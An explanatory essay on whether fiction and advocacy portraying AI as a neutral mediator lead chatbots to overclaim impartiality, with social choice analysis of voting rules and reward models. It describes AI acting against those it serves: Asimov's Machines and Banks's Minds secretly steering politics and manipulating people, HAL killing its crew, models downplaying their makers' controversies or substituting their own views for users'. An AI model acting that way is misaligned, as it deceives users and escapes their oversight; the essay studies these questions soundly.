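# Portrayals of AI as a neutral mediator and their effect on model behaviour

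## What is the worry about portraying AI as a neutral mediator?

A neutral-mediator portrayal is a text that shows an AI settling disputes or combining people's preferences without values or interests of its own. Novels, essays and political campaigns all contain examples. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of human writing, some of it about AI. The worry is that a model trained on many such portrayals will describe itself in the same terms, and so claim more neutrality than it shows when people ask it about politics or bring it a quarrel. Nobody appears to have published a study that tests this by varying the portrayals in a model's training text and measuring the result. The existing evidence covers separate steps in this argument.

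Suppose a town of 1,000 households is about to vote on a levy of $200 a year per household to keep its library open. Ruth is for it, her neighbour Carl is against it, and Ruth asks a chatbot to settle their disagreement. The chatbot replies that it has no stake in the dispute and merely weighs everyone's interests. It then supports the levy because more households would gain than lose.

Suppose 600 households use the library and would each pay up to $250 a year to keep it, while the other 400 never go. The levy wins 600 to 400 if we count households. It loses if we count dollars, because the users gain $50 each, or $30,000 in all, while the non-users lose $200 each, or $80,000 in all. If the users are poorer and a dollar matters three times as much to them, the levy wins again, by 90,000 weighted dollars to 80,000. The chatbot counted households, but it could have used another method, and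 Ruth can't tell from the phrase "weighs everyone's interests" which method it used or why.

The reply makes other choices too. It leaves out people from the next town who borrow books. It treats Carl's objection as a loss of $200, but Carl may think that a town shouldn't run a library at all, in which case he would object just as much if somebody else paid his share. A reply that avoided a verdict would also have had problems. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) imagine a chatbot that answers a question about how much of a budget should go to schools by giving the current share, which readers may take as an endorsement. They also argue that staying out of a dispute favours whichever side is already stronger, and that the moderate view between two camps is itself a political position, so a $100 levy would not have been a neutral compromise either.

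The chatbot presents itself as a value-free aggregator, an imagined system that combines many people's preferences into one decision without adding any value judgement, but its reply is full of value judgements. The advice may still be good. A sensible friend might have told Ruth the same thing, but probably wouldn't have claimed to be only combining people's preferences.

### How a model might pick up the idea

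Developers build a chatbot in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in documents from a very large collection, while the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, points out that to continue a story about two rivals for one job, a model has to represent what each rival wants. A pretrained model can therefore write in the voice of many characters, including fictional AIs.

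Post-training is the later training that turns this text predictor into an assistant with particular manners and rules. Developers give the model conversations between a user and an assistant and reinforce the kinds of answer they prefer. The model's persona is the character it enacts when it answers, including its traits, aims and way of describing itself.

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects and refines the assistant's persona from those the model learned in pretraining. Because the assistant is an AI, the model draws on what its training text contains about AIs. In one example, they wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, up to a mention of its "secret goal", and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. An AI with this goal is a stock character in writing about AI takeover, and they think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training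 encouraged the goal. The prompt strongly suggested a villain, so the example is better evidence that the model can produce this character than that the character shapes its ordinary answers. They are also unsure how complete their account is. But if a model can learn the paperclip maker from pretraining text, it can presumably learn the character of an impartial arbiter in the same way.

The hypothesis has four links:

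1. Neutral-mediator portrayals are present in the text on which developers train models.
2. Models learn from these portrayals what an AI is like.
3. The lesson survives post-training.
4. The lesson changes what models claim about themselves more than it changes their conduct, meaning what they do when they answer, advise, summarise or mediate.

All four have to hold, and the evidence for them is uneven. Anyone can find the portrayals in a library, but outsiders cannot count them in a training set because companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models, as the researcher Rafael Batista said in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026). On learning and survival, Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of malign AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse,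 and adding descriptions of benign AI made it behave better. Those descriptions concerned good and bad behaviour in general rather than neutral mediation specifically. Developers may also train models directly to describe themselves as neutral, in which case the novels and essays could add little or nothing.

There is better evidence that a model's behaviour can differ from how it describes itself, though none of it concerns politics. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits peculiar to chatbots, such as needless refusals, and put each item to each model 30 times. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' actual answers. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The trait closest to neutrality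 was "deference", which covers staying in scope and withholding judgement. Its correlation was −0.10, but the margin of error was wide and the human ratings were not very reliable. Contreras suggests that post-training shapes what models write about themselves without making their behaviour match it.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) found a similar split in an experiment. Instructing models to take on an agreeable persona sharply raised their self-ratings for agreeableness but hardly changed their tendency to give way to a user's opinion. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but here it came from an instruction in the prompt. A lesson learned over the whole of pretraining might well affect behaviour more.

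### Three ways to claim neutrality

A neutrality claim is a model's statement about its own impartiality. These claims vary widely in strength. A model may state an aim ("I try to be balanced"), an achievement ("I am neutral") or a lack of values ("I have no values").

When Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, went through his ballot with ChatGPT in September 2026, the chatbot told him it should not "try to manipulate your political views or tell you how to vote", but could compare candidates by criteria he chose, according to NPR. This is a claim about the model's aims. Evidence for such an aim could come from the developer's training rules or from the model's conduct, for instance if it corrects an imbalance once a user points it out. A measured slant, meaning a tendency to treat one political side more favourably than another, does not refute the claim, because a model can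 try to be neutral and fail. Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. A claim about aims is therefore the easiest of these claims to defend and the least informative. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, goes further when it writes that it monitors bias "to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral", since "keep" implies that they already are.

To show that a model is neutral, a developer needs a standard of neutrality, a stated range of topics and a measurement. This can take a lot of work. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people evaluated 1,600 answers from leading models to 200 prompts from Reddit users, to test whether liberals and conservatives approved of the answers equally. The default answers of every model except xAI's Grok won more approval on average from liberals. On a few issues, though, conservatives approved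 more of most models' answers, so a model's claim to be neutral can be true on one subject and false on another.

A model's political leaning can also depend on the language of the question. Yuksel, Catalbas and Oc (2025), in *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI*, gave a standard political questionnaire to two long-superseded models in 14 languages. ChatGPT scored on the economic left and the socially liberal side in 13 of them. In Persian, it scored slightly right of centre and on the authoritarian side.

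A model may be neutral in one sense but not in another. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. He held that no one could satisfy all three together, and thought neutrality of effect plainly impossible. A chatbot that applies the same rules to both sides of the library dispute may still help one side win.

The strongest claim of neutrality is that a model has no values or preferences at all. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked directly, has described itself as a language model that holds no specific views or preferences. This would be true only if the model had no stable pattern of favouring anything on any subject, so a single robust pattern is enough to refute it. *Values in the Wild* (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude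 and found that it tends to express a recognisable set of values, centred on competent and supportive help and a strong sense of ethics. Even a perfectly balanced model would not be free of values, because balance is itself a value. Fisher and colleagues note that political neutrality already affirms tolerance and civility.

Read charitably, "I have no values" may mean only that the model feels no conviction of the kind a person feels, and no measurement of slant can refute that. But when Ruth asks about the levy, she wants to know whether something is biasing the advice, not what the model feels.

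A chatbot should be similarly careful about saying "I have no stake." *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some models play down controversies about the companies that made them. A chatbot may well have no stake in a library levy, but a user asking about a bill to regulate AI companies has reason to check whether the claim is true.

Overclaiming neutrality means claiming more neutrality than a model's measured conduct supports. A model with a marked slant does not overclaim if it openly discloses the slant, but a model that tells users it has no values does, even if its answers are almost perfectly even. Yuksel and colleagues conclude that AI tools should stop asserting that they have no political tendencies and strive for neutrality instead.

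### Could the portrayals make models fairer?

The same portrayals might do good. A story about an impartial arbiter usually shows the arbiter hearing each party and applying one rule to both, so a model that learns to describe itself as impartial may also learn these habits. People often grow into roles this way. A new judge who takes the ideal of impartiality seriously will probably judge more fairly as a result. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories of admirable AIs to training data for much the same reason, and the experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this, because the text changed how the assistants behaved. If neutral-mediator portrayals work like that, models will act more impartially as well as claim to be impartial, and the last link of the hypothesis fails even if the other three hold.

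The optimistic and pessimistic accounts can both be partly right. A model might become somewhat more even-handed but much more emphatic about its neutrality, so that its advice improves while its overclaiming gets worse. To tell these outcomes apart, a study would have to measure the same models' claims of neutrality and actual behaviour before and after a change in the training text.

### Why the difference matters to people who take advice

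A fair number of people now ask chatbots political questions. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) estimated that as many as 13% of eligible British voters used one to research their choice in the week before the 2024 election. Of those who used chatbots for political information, 62% thought them politically neutral. In *How AI is shaping elections*, a 2026 survey of 2,137 UK adults, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen found that 4.5% had used AI to help decide whom to vote for and 14.1% were open to doing so. This need not be bad for voters, since people who researched issues with a chatbot in Luettgau and colleagues' experiments learned as much as people who used a search engine.

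Political advice involves judgement as well as information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how to keep a Republican out of the top two places in a mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. This was hardly covert influence, since the user had set the goal, but the answer still relied on a judgement about tactics. Both women advanced and the Republican lost. Slant can also be harder to see. In the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026), the computer scientist Stephanie Brandl explains that chatbots rarely tell anyone outright to vote for a party. The bias lies in which arguments they emphasise and which parties they recommend more often. A user who sees only one answer can't tell that a chatbot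 recommends some parties more often than others.

People seem to find an AI's advice more persuasive when they believe it is neutral. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk Americans out of an economic misconception. Telling them beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their own party cut its persuasive effect by 28%. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a more general warning, that chatbots can have motives and may present information selectively, and found that it cut the effect by about half. But in an earlier experiment, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants who recognised a model's bias were swayed as much as those who did not. Perhaps a warning before the conversation makes people more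 cautious than noticing bias partway through. None of the three experiments varied what the chatbot claimed about itself, so we can only infer how a sentence like "I have no stake" affects the person reading it.

In a dispute, the claim that the AI is neutral also reaches someone who never asked for its advice. Ruth types the question and chooses which facts to include. Carl hears about it afterwards, when she tells him that a neutral party agreed with her.

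## How do fiction and advocacy portray AI as a neutral mediator?

The idea that a machine could be the neutral party in a quarrel like Ruth and Carl's is much older than chatbots. Isaac Asimov wrote two well-known stories about it in the 1950s. It has since appeared in proposals for reforming democracy, and in 2025 Albania's prime minister gave a cabinet post to a chatbot partly because of this idea. These portrayals differ in what the AI decides, whose wishes it consults, and whether the author believes it is neutral. The last difference matters for the hypothesis because a model that learns from a story in which a supposedly impartial machine turns out to be steering people may learn to express distrust of such claims rather than repeat them.

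### Asimov's two computers

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four giant computers called the Machines run the world economy of 2052, one for each region. They calculate how much steel to make and how many people each plant should employ. They use economic data to find the plan that does humanity the most good, applying that fixed rule instead of holding a vote or tallying what people want. All of Asimov's robots obey a First Law against harming human beings. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that "the Machines work not for any single human being, but for all humanity" (quoted in Shmoop's *I, Robot Morality and Ethics Quotes*).

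The plot concerns small mistakes, such as a steel company overproducing and a canal falling behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects sabotage by an anti-Machine group called the Society for Humanity, but when he asks for an explanation, he is told that the matter admits of none. Calvin works out that the Machines are making the mistakes on purpose. The plot summary in COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* explains that they cause economic disturbances to push the Society's members out of positions of power, because anyone who harms the Machines also harms humanity. The Machines have therefore secretly taken a side in a political dispute about themselves, and have damaged a few careers to win it.

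Asimov shows that the Machines' rule isn't neutral but still approves of it, though a modern reader may expect a warning. Byerley calls the discovery horrible. Calvin replies "Perhaps how wonderful!", since the Machines have made wars and slumps avoidable, and she wins the argument.

*The Evitable Conflict* also contains a practical objection to adding up what people want. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, points out that people buy cotton partly by how it feels and can't explain what feels good to them. According to LitCharts, this leaves no data to give the Machines. The same would be true of Carl if he felt strongly that the levy was wrong but couldn't say why.

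"Franchise" (1955) comes closer to portraying a purely value-free aggregator. It takes place in November 2008, when a computer called Multivac has almost replaced elections. Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013) reprints the economist Tyler Cowen's description of how it works. Multivac takes in most of the available information about politics and the economy and estimates which candidate would win. Because it can't measure every influence on voters, it picks one representative citizen, asks about things like the price of eggs, and uses the answers to settle the election.

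The citizen in the story is Norman Muller, a shop clerk from Indiana, who never gets to choose between the candidates. By the end he is proud that the nation has exercised its "free, untrammeled franchise" through him, a phrase most readers will take as a joke at his expense. For all we know, Multivac's estimate is perfect, but Norman's father-in-law, who remembers when everybody voted, is troubled that people no longer do. Asimov asks whether neutrality is enough, without disputing that the computer is neutral. Of the famous stories, this is probably the most likely to teach a model that an AI could combine everybody's preferences without adding any of its own.

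### Banks's Minds

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, describe an interstellar society in which AIs called Minds run the spaceships and artificial worlds where people live. The Minds make nearly all practical decisions and serve the residents' wishes. This is easier for them than for a town council because the Culture has abundant resources and no money, so residents don't have to argue over taxes such as a library levy. The citizens do vote on some large questions, including whether to fight the war in the first book.

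But the Minds have personalities. They choose their own names, hold grudges and have hobbies. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture manoeuvres a champion game player, partly through blackmail, into a tournament in a cruel foreign empire, which then collapses as the Minds had hoped. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds conspires to provoke a war with a sadistic species because they think the species ought to be stopped. They may be right, but they are acting on their own moral views and hiding this from the people they serve.

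*Look to Windward* (2000) addresses value-free AI almost directly. Civilisations in the novel have tried to build a "perfect" AI, with no trace of its makers' culture, and every such AI promptly leaves the material universe for a higher plane. Without its makers' attachments, it apparently sees no reason to stay and look after them. This suggests that a mediator has to care about something to be useful, if only about the quarrel ending well, though a plot device proves nothing about real systems. Banks plainly likes the Minds for their values, and he defended their society in an essay, "A Few Notes on the Culture" (1994).

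The best-known fiction therefore gives the hypothesis less support than one might expect. A model that represented these books accurately would learn that an AI that seems above politics often isn't. But models also train on a lot of text about the books, such as study guides, reviews and passing jokes. A blog post that mentions "Asimov's computers that run the world fairly" leaves out the damaged careers. If such short versions greatly outnumber the stories, a model could learn the idea of a neutral machine without the irony.

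### Proposals to let AI combine people's wishes

People who want to build AI mediators have more reason than novelists to present them as neutral, but some are careful not to.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, wrote "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" in 2004 about how to choose a goal for an AI powerful enough to remake the world. He did not want the programmers to impose their own goals, so he proposed that the AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. The AI would apply this reasoning to everybody alive and to much harder questions, predicting how each person's wishes would develop with more knowledge and reflection. It would act only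 where the predicted wishes agree, and Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for disagreement to prevent an action than for agreement to permit one.

In this design the AI adds no wishes of its own, which makes it perhaps the most ambitious neutral mediator anyone has proposed. But somebody must still decide whose minds to include, what counts as knowing more, and how much agreement is enough, and Yudkowsky held the programmers responsible for these decisions. He also considered letting one person, a "Last Judge", look at the predicted result and veto it, which there would be little need for if the procedure were sure to be neutral. An AI that does nothing when people disagree also affects the outcome. If Ruth and Carl would go on disagreeing however much they knew, doing nothing would favour whoever is happy with the status quo. Fisher and colleagues make the same objection to chatbots that stay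 out of disputes.

In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective behaviour, proposed automating politicians by giving every citizen a software agent that votes on laws for them. People would choose an agent from an open market and decide what data to give it, such as their reading habits or their answers to a questionnaire. The agent would predict how its owner would vote on each bill, and the owner could let it vote automatically or approve each vote.

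An agent of this kind ought to be as partisan as its owner. Any neutrality in the system comes from every agent counting equally and representing its owner equally well. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Hidalgo, Jairo Gudiño and Umberto Grandi tested how well models can represent people. They asked Brazilians about policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, trained language models on some of the answers, and had the models predict the rest. The models did better than a rule that assumed people always back the policies of the candidate on their side. That is encouraging, but the rule is fairly easy to beat. If the remaining errors mostly affect people with unusual views, those people lose some of their voting power, even though nobody intended it.

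By 2026 advocates had capable language models to work with, and they disagreed about how much the models should do. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to help citizens deliberate by translating, summarising thousands of comments, prompting reflection and pointing out unnoticed agreement. But they write that "AI should inform and enable choices, not make them." They approve of AI that finds consensus among positions people have already stated, but warn that AI which writes its own consensus statements may replace the deliberation.

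This portrays AI as a neutral mediator only in places. They write that none of their mechanisms requires the AI to make judgements for the participants, but a summary of thousands of comments has to leave most of them out, and choosing which ones is surely a judgement. They more or less concede this elsewhere in the paper, where they acknowledge that models' summaries underrepresent minority views and that models tend to express the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also say that the job "requires normative commitments to procedural values", such as an equal voice and mutual respect. So the AI they recommend is supposed to have values, though only about how people should conduct the discussion.

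Enríquez and colleagues also mention that people are bad at telling when a chatbot is neutral. In experiments they cite, participants thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although the two were equally slanted in opposite directions. A facilitator could thus earn a reputation for neutrality by flattering each person in private.

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) let AI agents deliberate in people's place. On their public website, an agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and then joins discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks possible group statements and sometimes drafts one. A voting formula picks the winning statement from all the rankings. Much like portrayals of AI as a neutral mediator, the paper describes agents that "do not hold perspectives of their own" and whose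 writing serves only to bring a user's perspective into the system.

Low and colleagues also checked how well the agents represented people by scoring how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote from stored memory averaged 0.745. When agents first interviewed their users about the topic, the average was 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from interviews. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as alike, and longer user profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive.

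Low and colleagues suggest that the model may be expressing its own leanings on a topic instead of what it knows about the user, but the evidence is thin. Some of the similarity could come from a shared writing style, since two people with opposite views can open with the same phrase, and users who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, an agent with no perspective of its own should have sounded more like its user as it learned more about them. The claim and the evidence against it appear a few pages apart, so a future model trained on this paper would encounter both.

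### The minister with no interests

Albania's government portrayed an AI as an incorruptible official, and newspapers around the world covered it. The AI, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find documents on the government's online services portal. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted it to minister, with the task of fighting corruption in public procurement, the process by which a government awards contracts. He promised that "public tenders will be 100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The idea is appealing because software, unlike an official, has no use for a bribe.

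On 18 September 2025, Albania's AI-generated minister gave a three-minute speech to parliament, appearing on two large screens as a woman in traditional dress (Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). The avatar admitted to having no citizenship but added that it had "no personal ambition or interests either". After listing duties, accountability, transparency and non-discriminatory service, it told members that it embodied "such values as strictly as every human colleague", and maybe more so. The avatar therefore denied having interests but claimed to have good values, which is a weaker claim to neutrality than "I have no values".

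This evidence shows how a government chose to portray an AI, not how a model describes itself without a script. Saturday Star's *'I'm not here to replace people' AI minister speaks to parliament* (2025) noted that the origin of the speech was unclear, and a person may have written every line. But news reports are the kind of text that ends up in training data.

People built Diella and decide what it does, even if it has no interests of its own. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A month later, DW found that the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj called it "just a chatbot".

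Prosecutors then turned to the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which had developed Diella. Tirana Times (2025) reported that an operation in December 2025 led to measures against eight people, including house arrest for AKSHI's director and deputy director. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises a later investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against AKSHI tenders. As of August 2026, the two officials and two company owners had been charged but not indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

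There is no sign that Diella itself acted corruptly, but the case shows why "no personal interests" is a weak guarantee. Suppose an official writes the requirements for a contract so that only one company can meet them. Software that scores the bids impartially will then give that company the contract, and its impartiality will make the result look fair.

By late 2026 the government was describing Diella's job more cautiously. Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, reported for the public broadcaster on 17 November that Diella had presented a new model of centralised procurement. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, reports Rama's promise that Diella will oversee the writing of technical requirements, the setting of price limits and the evaluation of bids. Diella will also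 keep a virtual file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, to spare companies the paperwork. But Rama said that work on the new electronic system was only then ready to begin, and that humans would still make the decisions. Fourteen months after the promise of incorruptible tenders, the plan looked more like the assistant that Enríquez and colleagues recommend. If Diella does oversee the requirements as well as the bids, and someone trustworthy oversees Diella, that would at least address the problem of requirements written so that only one company is eligible.

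### Hostile machines, and how common each kind is

Many of the most famous AIs in fiction are killers. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, murders all but one of its crew. Skynet is nothing like a neutral mediator, but HAL is a harder case because early in the film it calmly assures an interviewer that computers of its type are "foolproof and incapable of error". The rest of the film shows viewers that a calm machine's claims about its own reliability may be worthless.

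Hostile portrayals might even encourage claims of neutrality. If people fear that an AI wants power, an obvious way to reassure them is to say that it wants nothing. Diella's speech to parliament seems to do this with the line "the real danger to constitutions has never been the machines", as quoted in Saturday Star. Because writers so often pair the fear with the reassurance, a model could learn both. This is speculation, but if it is right, removing the neutral mediators from a training set and leaving the villains in might still produce a model that claims to be neutral.

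Nobody seems to have published a count of how often each kind of AI appears in training text, so the first link of the hypothesis is unmeasured. The nearest studies measured other things. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, 2019) surveyed about 300 works and sorted their themes into four pairs of hopes and fears, such as a life of ease against the fear of becoming obsolete. Neutral mediation was not one of the pairs. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, 2017) analysed 30 years of New York Times coverage and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. This suggests that villains don't dominate everything people write about AI, but it doesn't show how often AI is portrayed as a mediator, since an optimistic article might be about medical AI.

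Commercial developers keep their training data private, but some research groups publish theirs, so an outsider could count the neutral-mediator portrayals in it. Suppose that one document in 10,000 contains such a portrayal, and that a program for finding them wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million documents there would be 100 real portrayals and about 10,000 false alarms, so people would have to check the results by hand. They would also have to record whether each text endorses, mocks or refutes the AI's neutrality. Otherwise, "The Evitable Conflict" and a press release calling an AI minister incorruptible would count as the same kind of portrayal.

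## Can anyone combine preferences without adding values?

Multivac, the computer in Asimov's "Franchise", turns a country's wishes into one result and apparently adds nothing to them. No real procedure can combine preferences without adding values, because the preferences don't determine how to combine them. Somebody has to decide whose preferences count, which options to offer, whether a strong preference outweighs a weak one, how to protect minorities, and which rule turns the answers into a decision. The choice of rule is a good test of this claim because it looks the most like plain arithmetic.

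### One set of preferences, three winners

Suppose the town next to Ruth and Carl's is also deciding what to do with its library. It can keep the library open all week (A), open it three days a week (B) or close it (C), and 100 residents rank these options:

- 40 people rank A over B over C.
- 35 people rank C over B over A.
- 25 people rank B over C over A.

Under plurality voting, everyone votes for a favourite and the option with the most votes wins, so A wins with 40. In a runoff, the option with the fewest first places drops out and people vote again on the other two. B drops out, its 25 supporters move to C, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and 0 for each third. A gets 80 points, B gets 125 and C gets 95, so B wins.

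The preferences are the same under all three rules, so an AI that knew all 100 people's preferences perfectly would still have to choose a rule.

The AI could ask the residents to choose the rule, but it would then need a rule for counting those votes. If the residents care only about the outcome, 40 will favour plurality, 35 the runoff and 25 the Borda count, and they will rank the rules just as they ranked the options. Whichever of the three rules is used to count the votes would then win.

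The choice still isn't arbitrary, because B has a strong case. In this group, 60 people prefer it to A and 65 prefer it to C, whereas 60 rank A last. Most people who saw these figures would probably pick B, but they would be relying on a principle, such as that the winner should beat each rival head to head. Someone who thinks enthusiastic support matters more than broad acceptance could reasonably reject that principle.

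Whoever writes the list of options can also change the result. Suppose an official who wants the library closed splits closure into two options, closing in June (C) and closing in July (D), and everybody ranks D just below C. With four options, the Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. B now gets 190 points and C gets 195, so the library closes in June, even though nobody has changed how they rank B against C. Under plurality, a near-copy hurts the option it resembles. If a second version of A took half of A's votes, each version would have 20, and C would win with 35.

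The remaining choices are harder to see in a table of votes. The 100 residents include no children and nobody who will move to the town in ten years, and the votes can't show whether those people ought to count. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly concludes that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, seems unable to settle deeper questions about who has standing and how to measure and add up what they want.

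Combining preferences also requires deciding how to account for their strength. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Adding the values gives a tie. Multiplying them favours the equal option, because 2 times 2 is more than 3 times 1. Whether to add or multiply depends on how much inequality matters. Some preferences may not fit on a scale at all, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls especially challenging for utilitarian addition. For example, a resident may have no idea how much money would make up for their town doing something they think towns shouldn't do.

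Protecting minorities also has drawbacks. If the town required a two-thirds majority for any change, the library would stay open all week, because only 60 people prefer either alternative. This would satisfy the 40 who like the current hours but frustrate everyone else. A more limited protection would give each person the final say over a few private matters. But the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that even this can conflict with following the group's unanimous preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

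### The voting rule inside a chatbot

Developers make the same choices when they train chatbots, whether or not they think of this as voting. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting which ones people will prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well.

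Halpern and colleagues explain that under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. An answer's rank depends on how likely a random person is to prefer it to a random alternative. In the vote on three options, that chance is 62.5% for B, the average of 60% and 65%.

Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair and throw away the size of the majority. This turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the vote with two closing dates, closing the library in June wins under the Borda count, but opening it three days a week (B) wins under the Copeland rule because it beats each of the other three options. Taking majorities first can therefore change which option wins, even though it looks like tidying up the data.

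Near-copies of answers are common because a model can phrase one answer in dozens of ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though somebody must still decide how to measure closeness. Real reward models also have to score new answers by the features they share with old ones. As a result, even when every person prefers one of two answers, the reward model can score the other higher. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common in commercial models.

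A chatbot that offers to weigh everyone's interests may itself have been shaped by something like an election, held under a rule its users never saw.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A cleverer rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to what any rule can do. He considered procedures that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, and asked for one that meets five conditions:

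- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties. If the group prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on where they put a third.

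No procedure meets all five. The Borda count fails the last condition, because if everyone had ranked the July closure at the bottom, B would have beaten C. Majority votes on pairs can fail the consistency condition. Suppose one person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

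The theorem does not show that all procedures are unfair or that group decisions are meaningless. Some writers, following the political scientist William Riker, have concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that nobody needs all five conditions, and their argument seems stronger. The library vote contains no circle because nobody ranks the compromise last. When opinions lie along a single line like this, majority votes between pairs of options never produce a circle. A town that knows its residents think this way can drop the requirement that its procedure handle every possible set of rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests relaxing the condition about third options instead.

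People can also give grades rather than rankings, or a procedure can compare how strongly different people feel. Arrow rejected such comparisons, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add" one person's utility to another's. But people often make them, as in the estimate that a dollar matters three times as much to the poorer library users in Ruth's town. The theorem doesn't apply to Ruth's question, because majority voting meets all the conditions when there are only two answers, but somebody first had to reduce the library's future to a yes or no.

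Even without Arrow's theorem, the library vote is enough to refute a chatbot's claim to combine preferences without adding values, because the same rankings can produce three different winners depending on the voting rule. The theorem shows that designers can't avoid choosing between rules by finding one with every attractive property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow himself described his conditions as "value judgments", so deciding which one to give up also requires values.

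### Can neutrality come in degrees?

A chatbot that can't be perfectly neutral might still be more neutral than another. Fisher and colleagues start from the philosopher Joseph Raz's claim in *The morality of freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". For Raz, someone who could affect how two parties fare is neutral if they help or hinder both equally, for the sake of that equality. Help can be more or less equal, so an adviser who gives Ruth five good arguments and Carl four is closer to neutral than one who gives Carl none.

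Judging neutrality requires a baseline, and choosing one is difficult. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) discusses Raz's example of Uruguay, which had no dealings with either Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. If Uruguay could have sold them something that only one of them lacked, selling it would have helped that side, while staying out would have left it short. Either course can look neutral or partisan, depending on the baseline, and Raz saw no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is whatever the parties could reasonably expect. Iwasa answers that reasonable expectations differ too. A developer could at least reduce this disagreement by publishing what its chatbot will do for each side.

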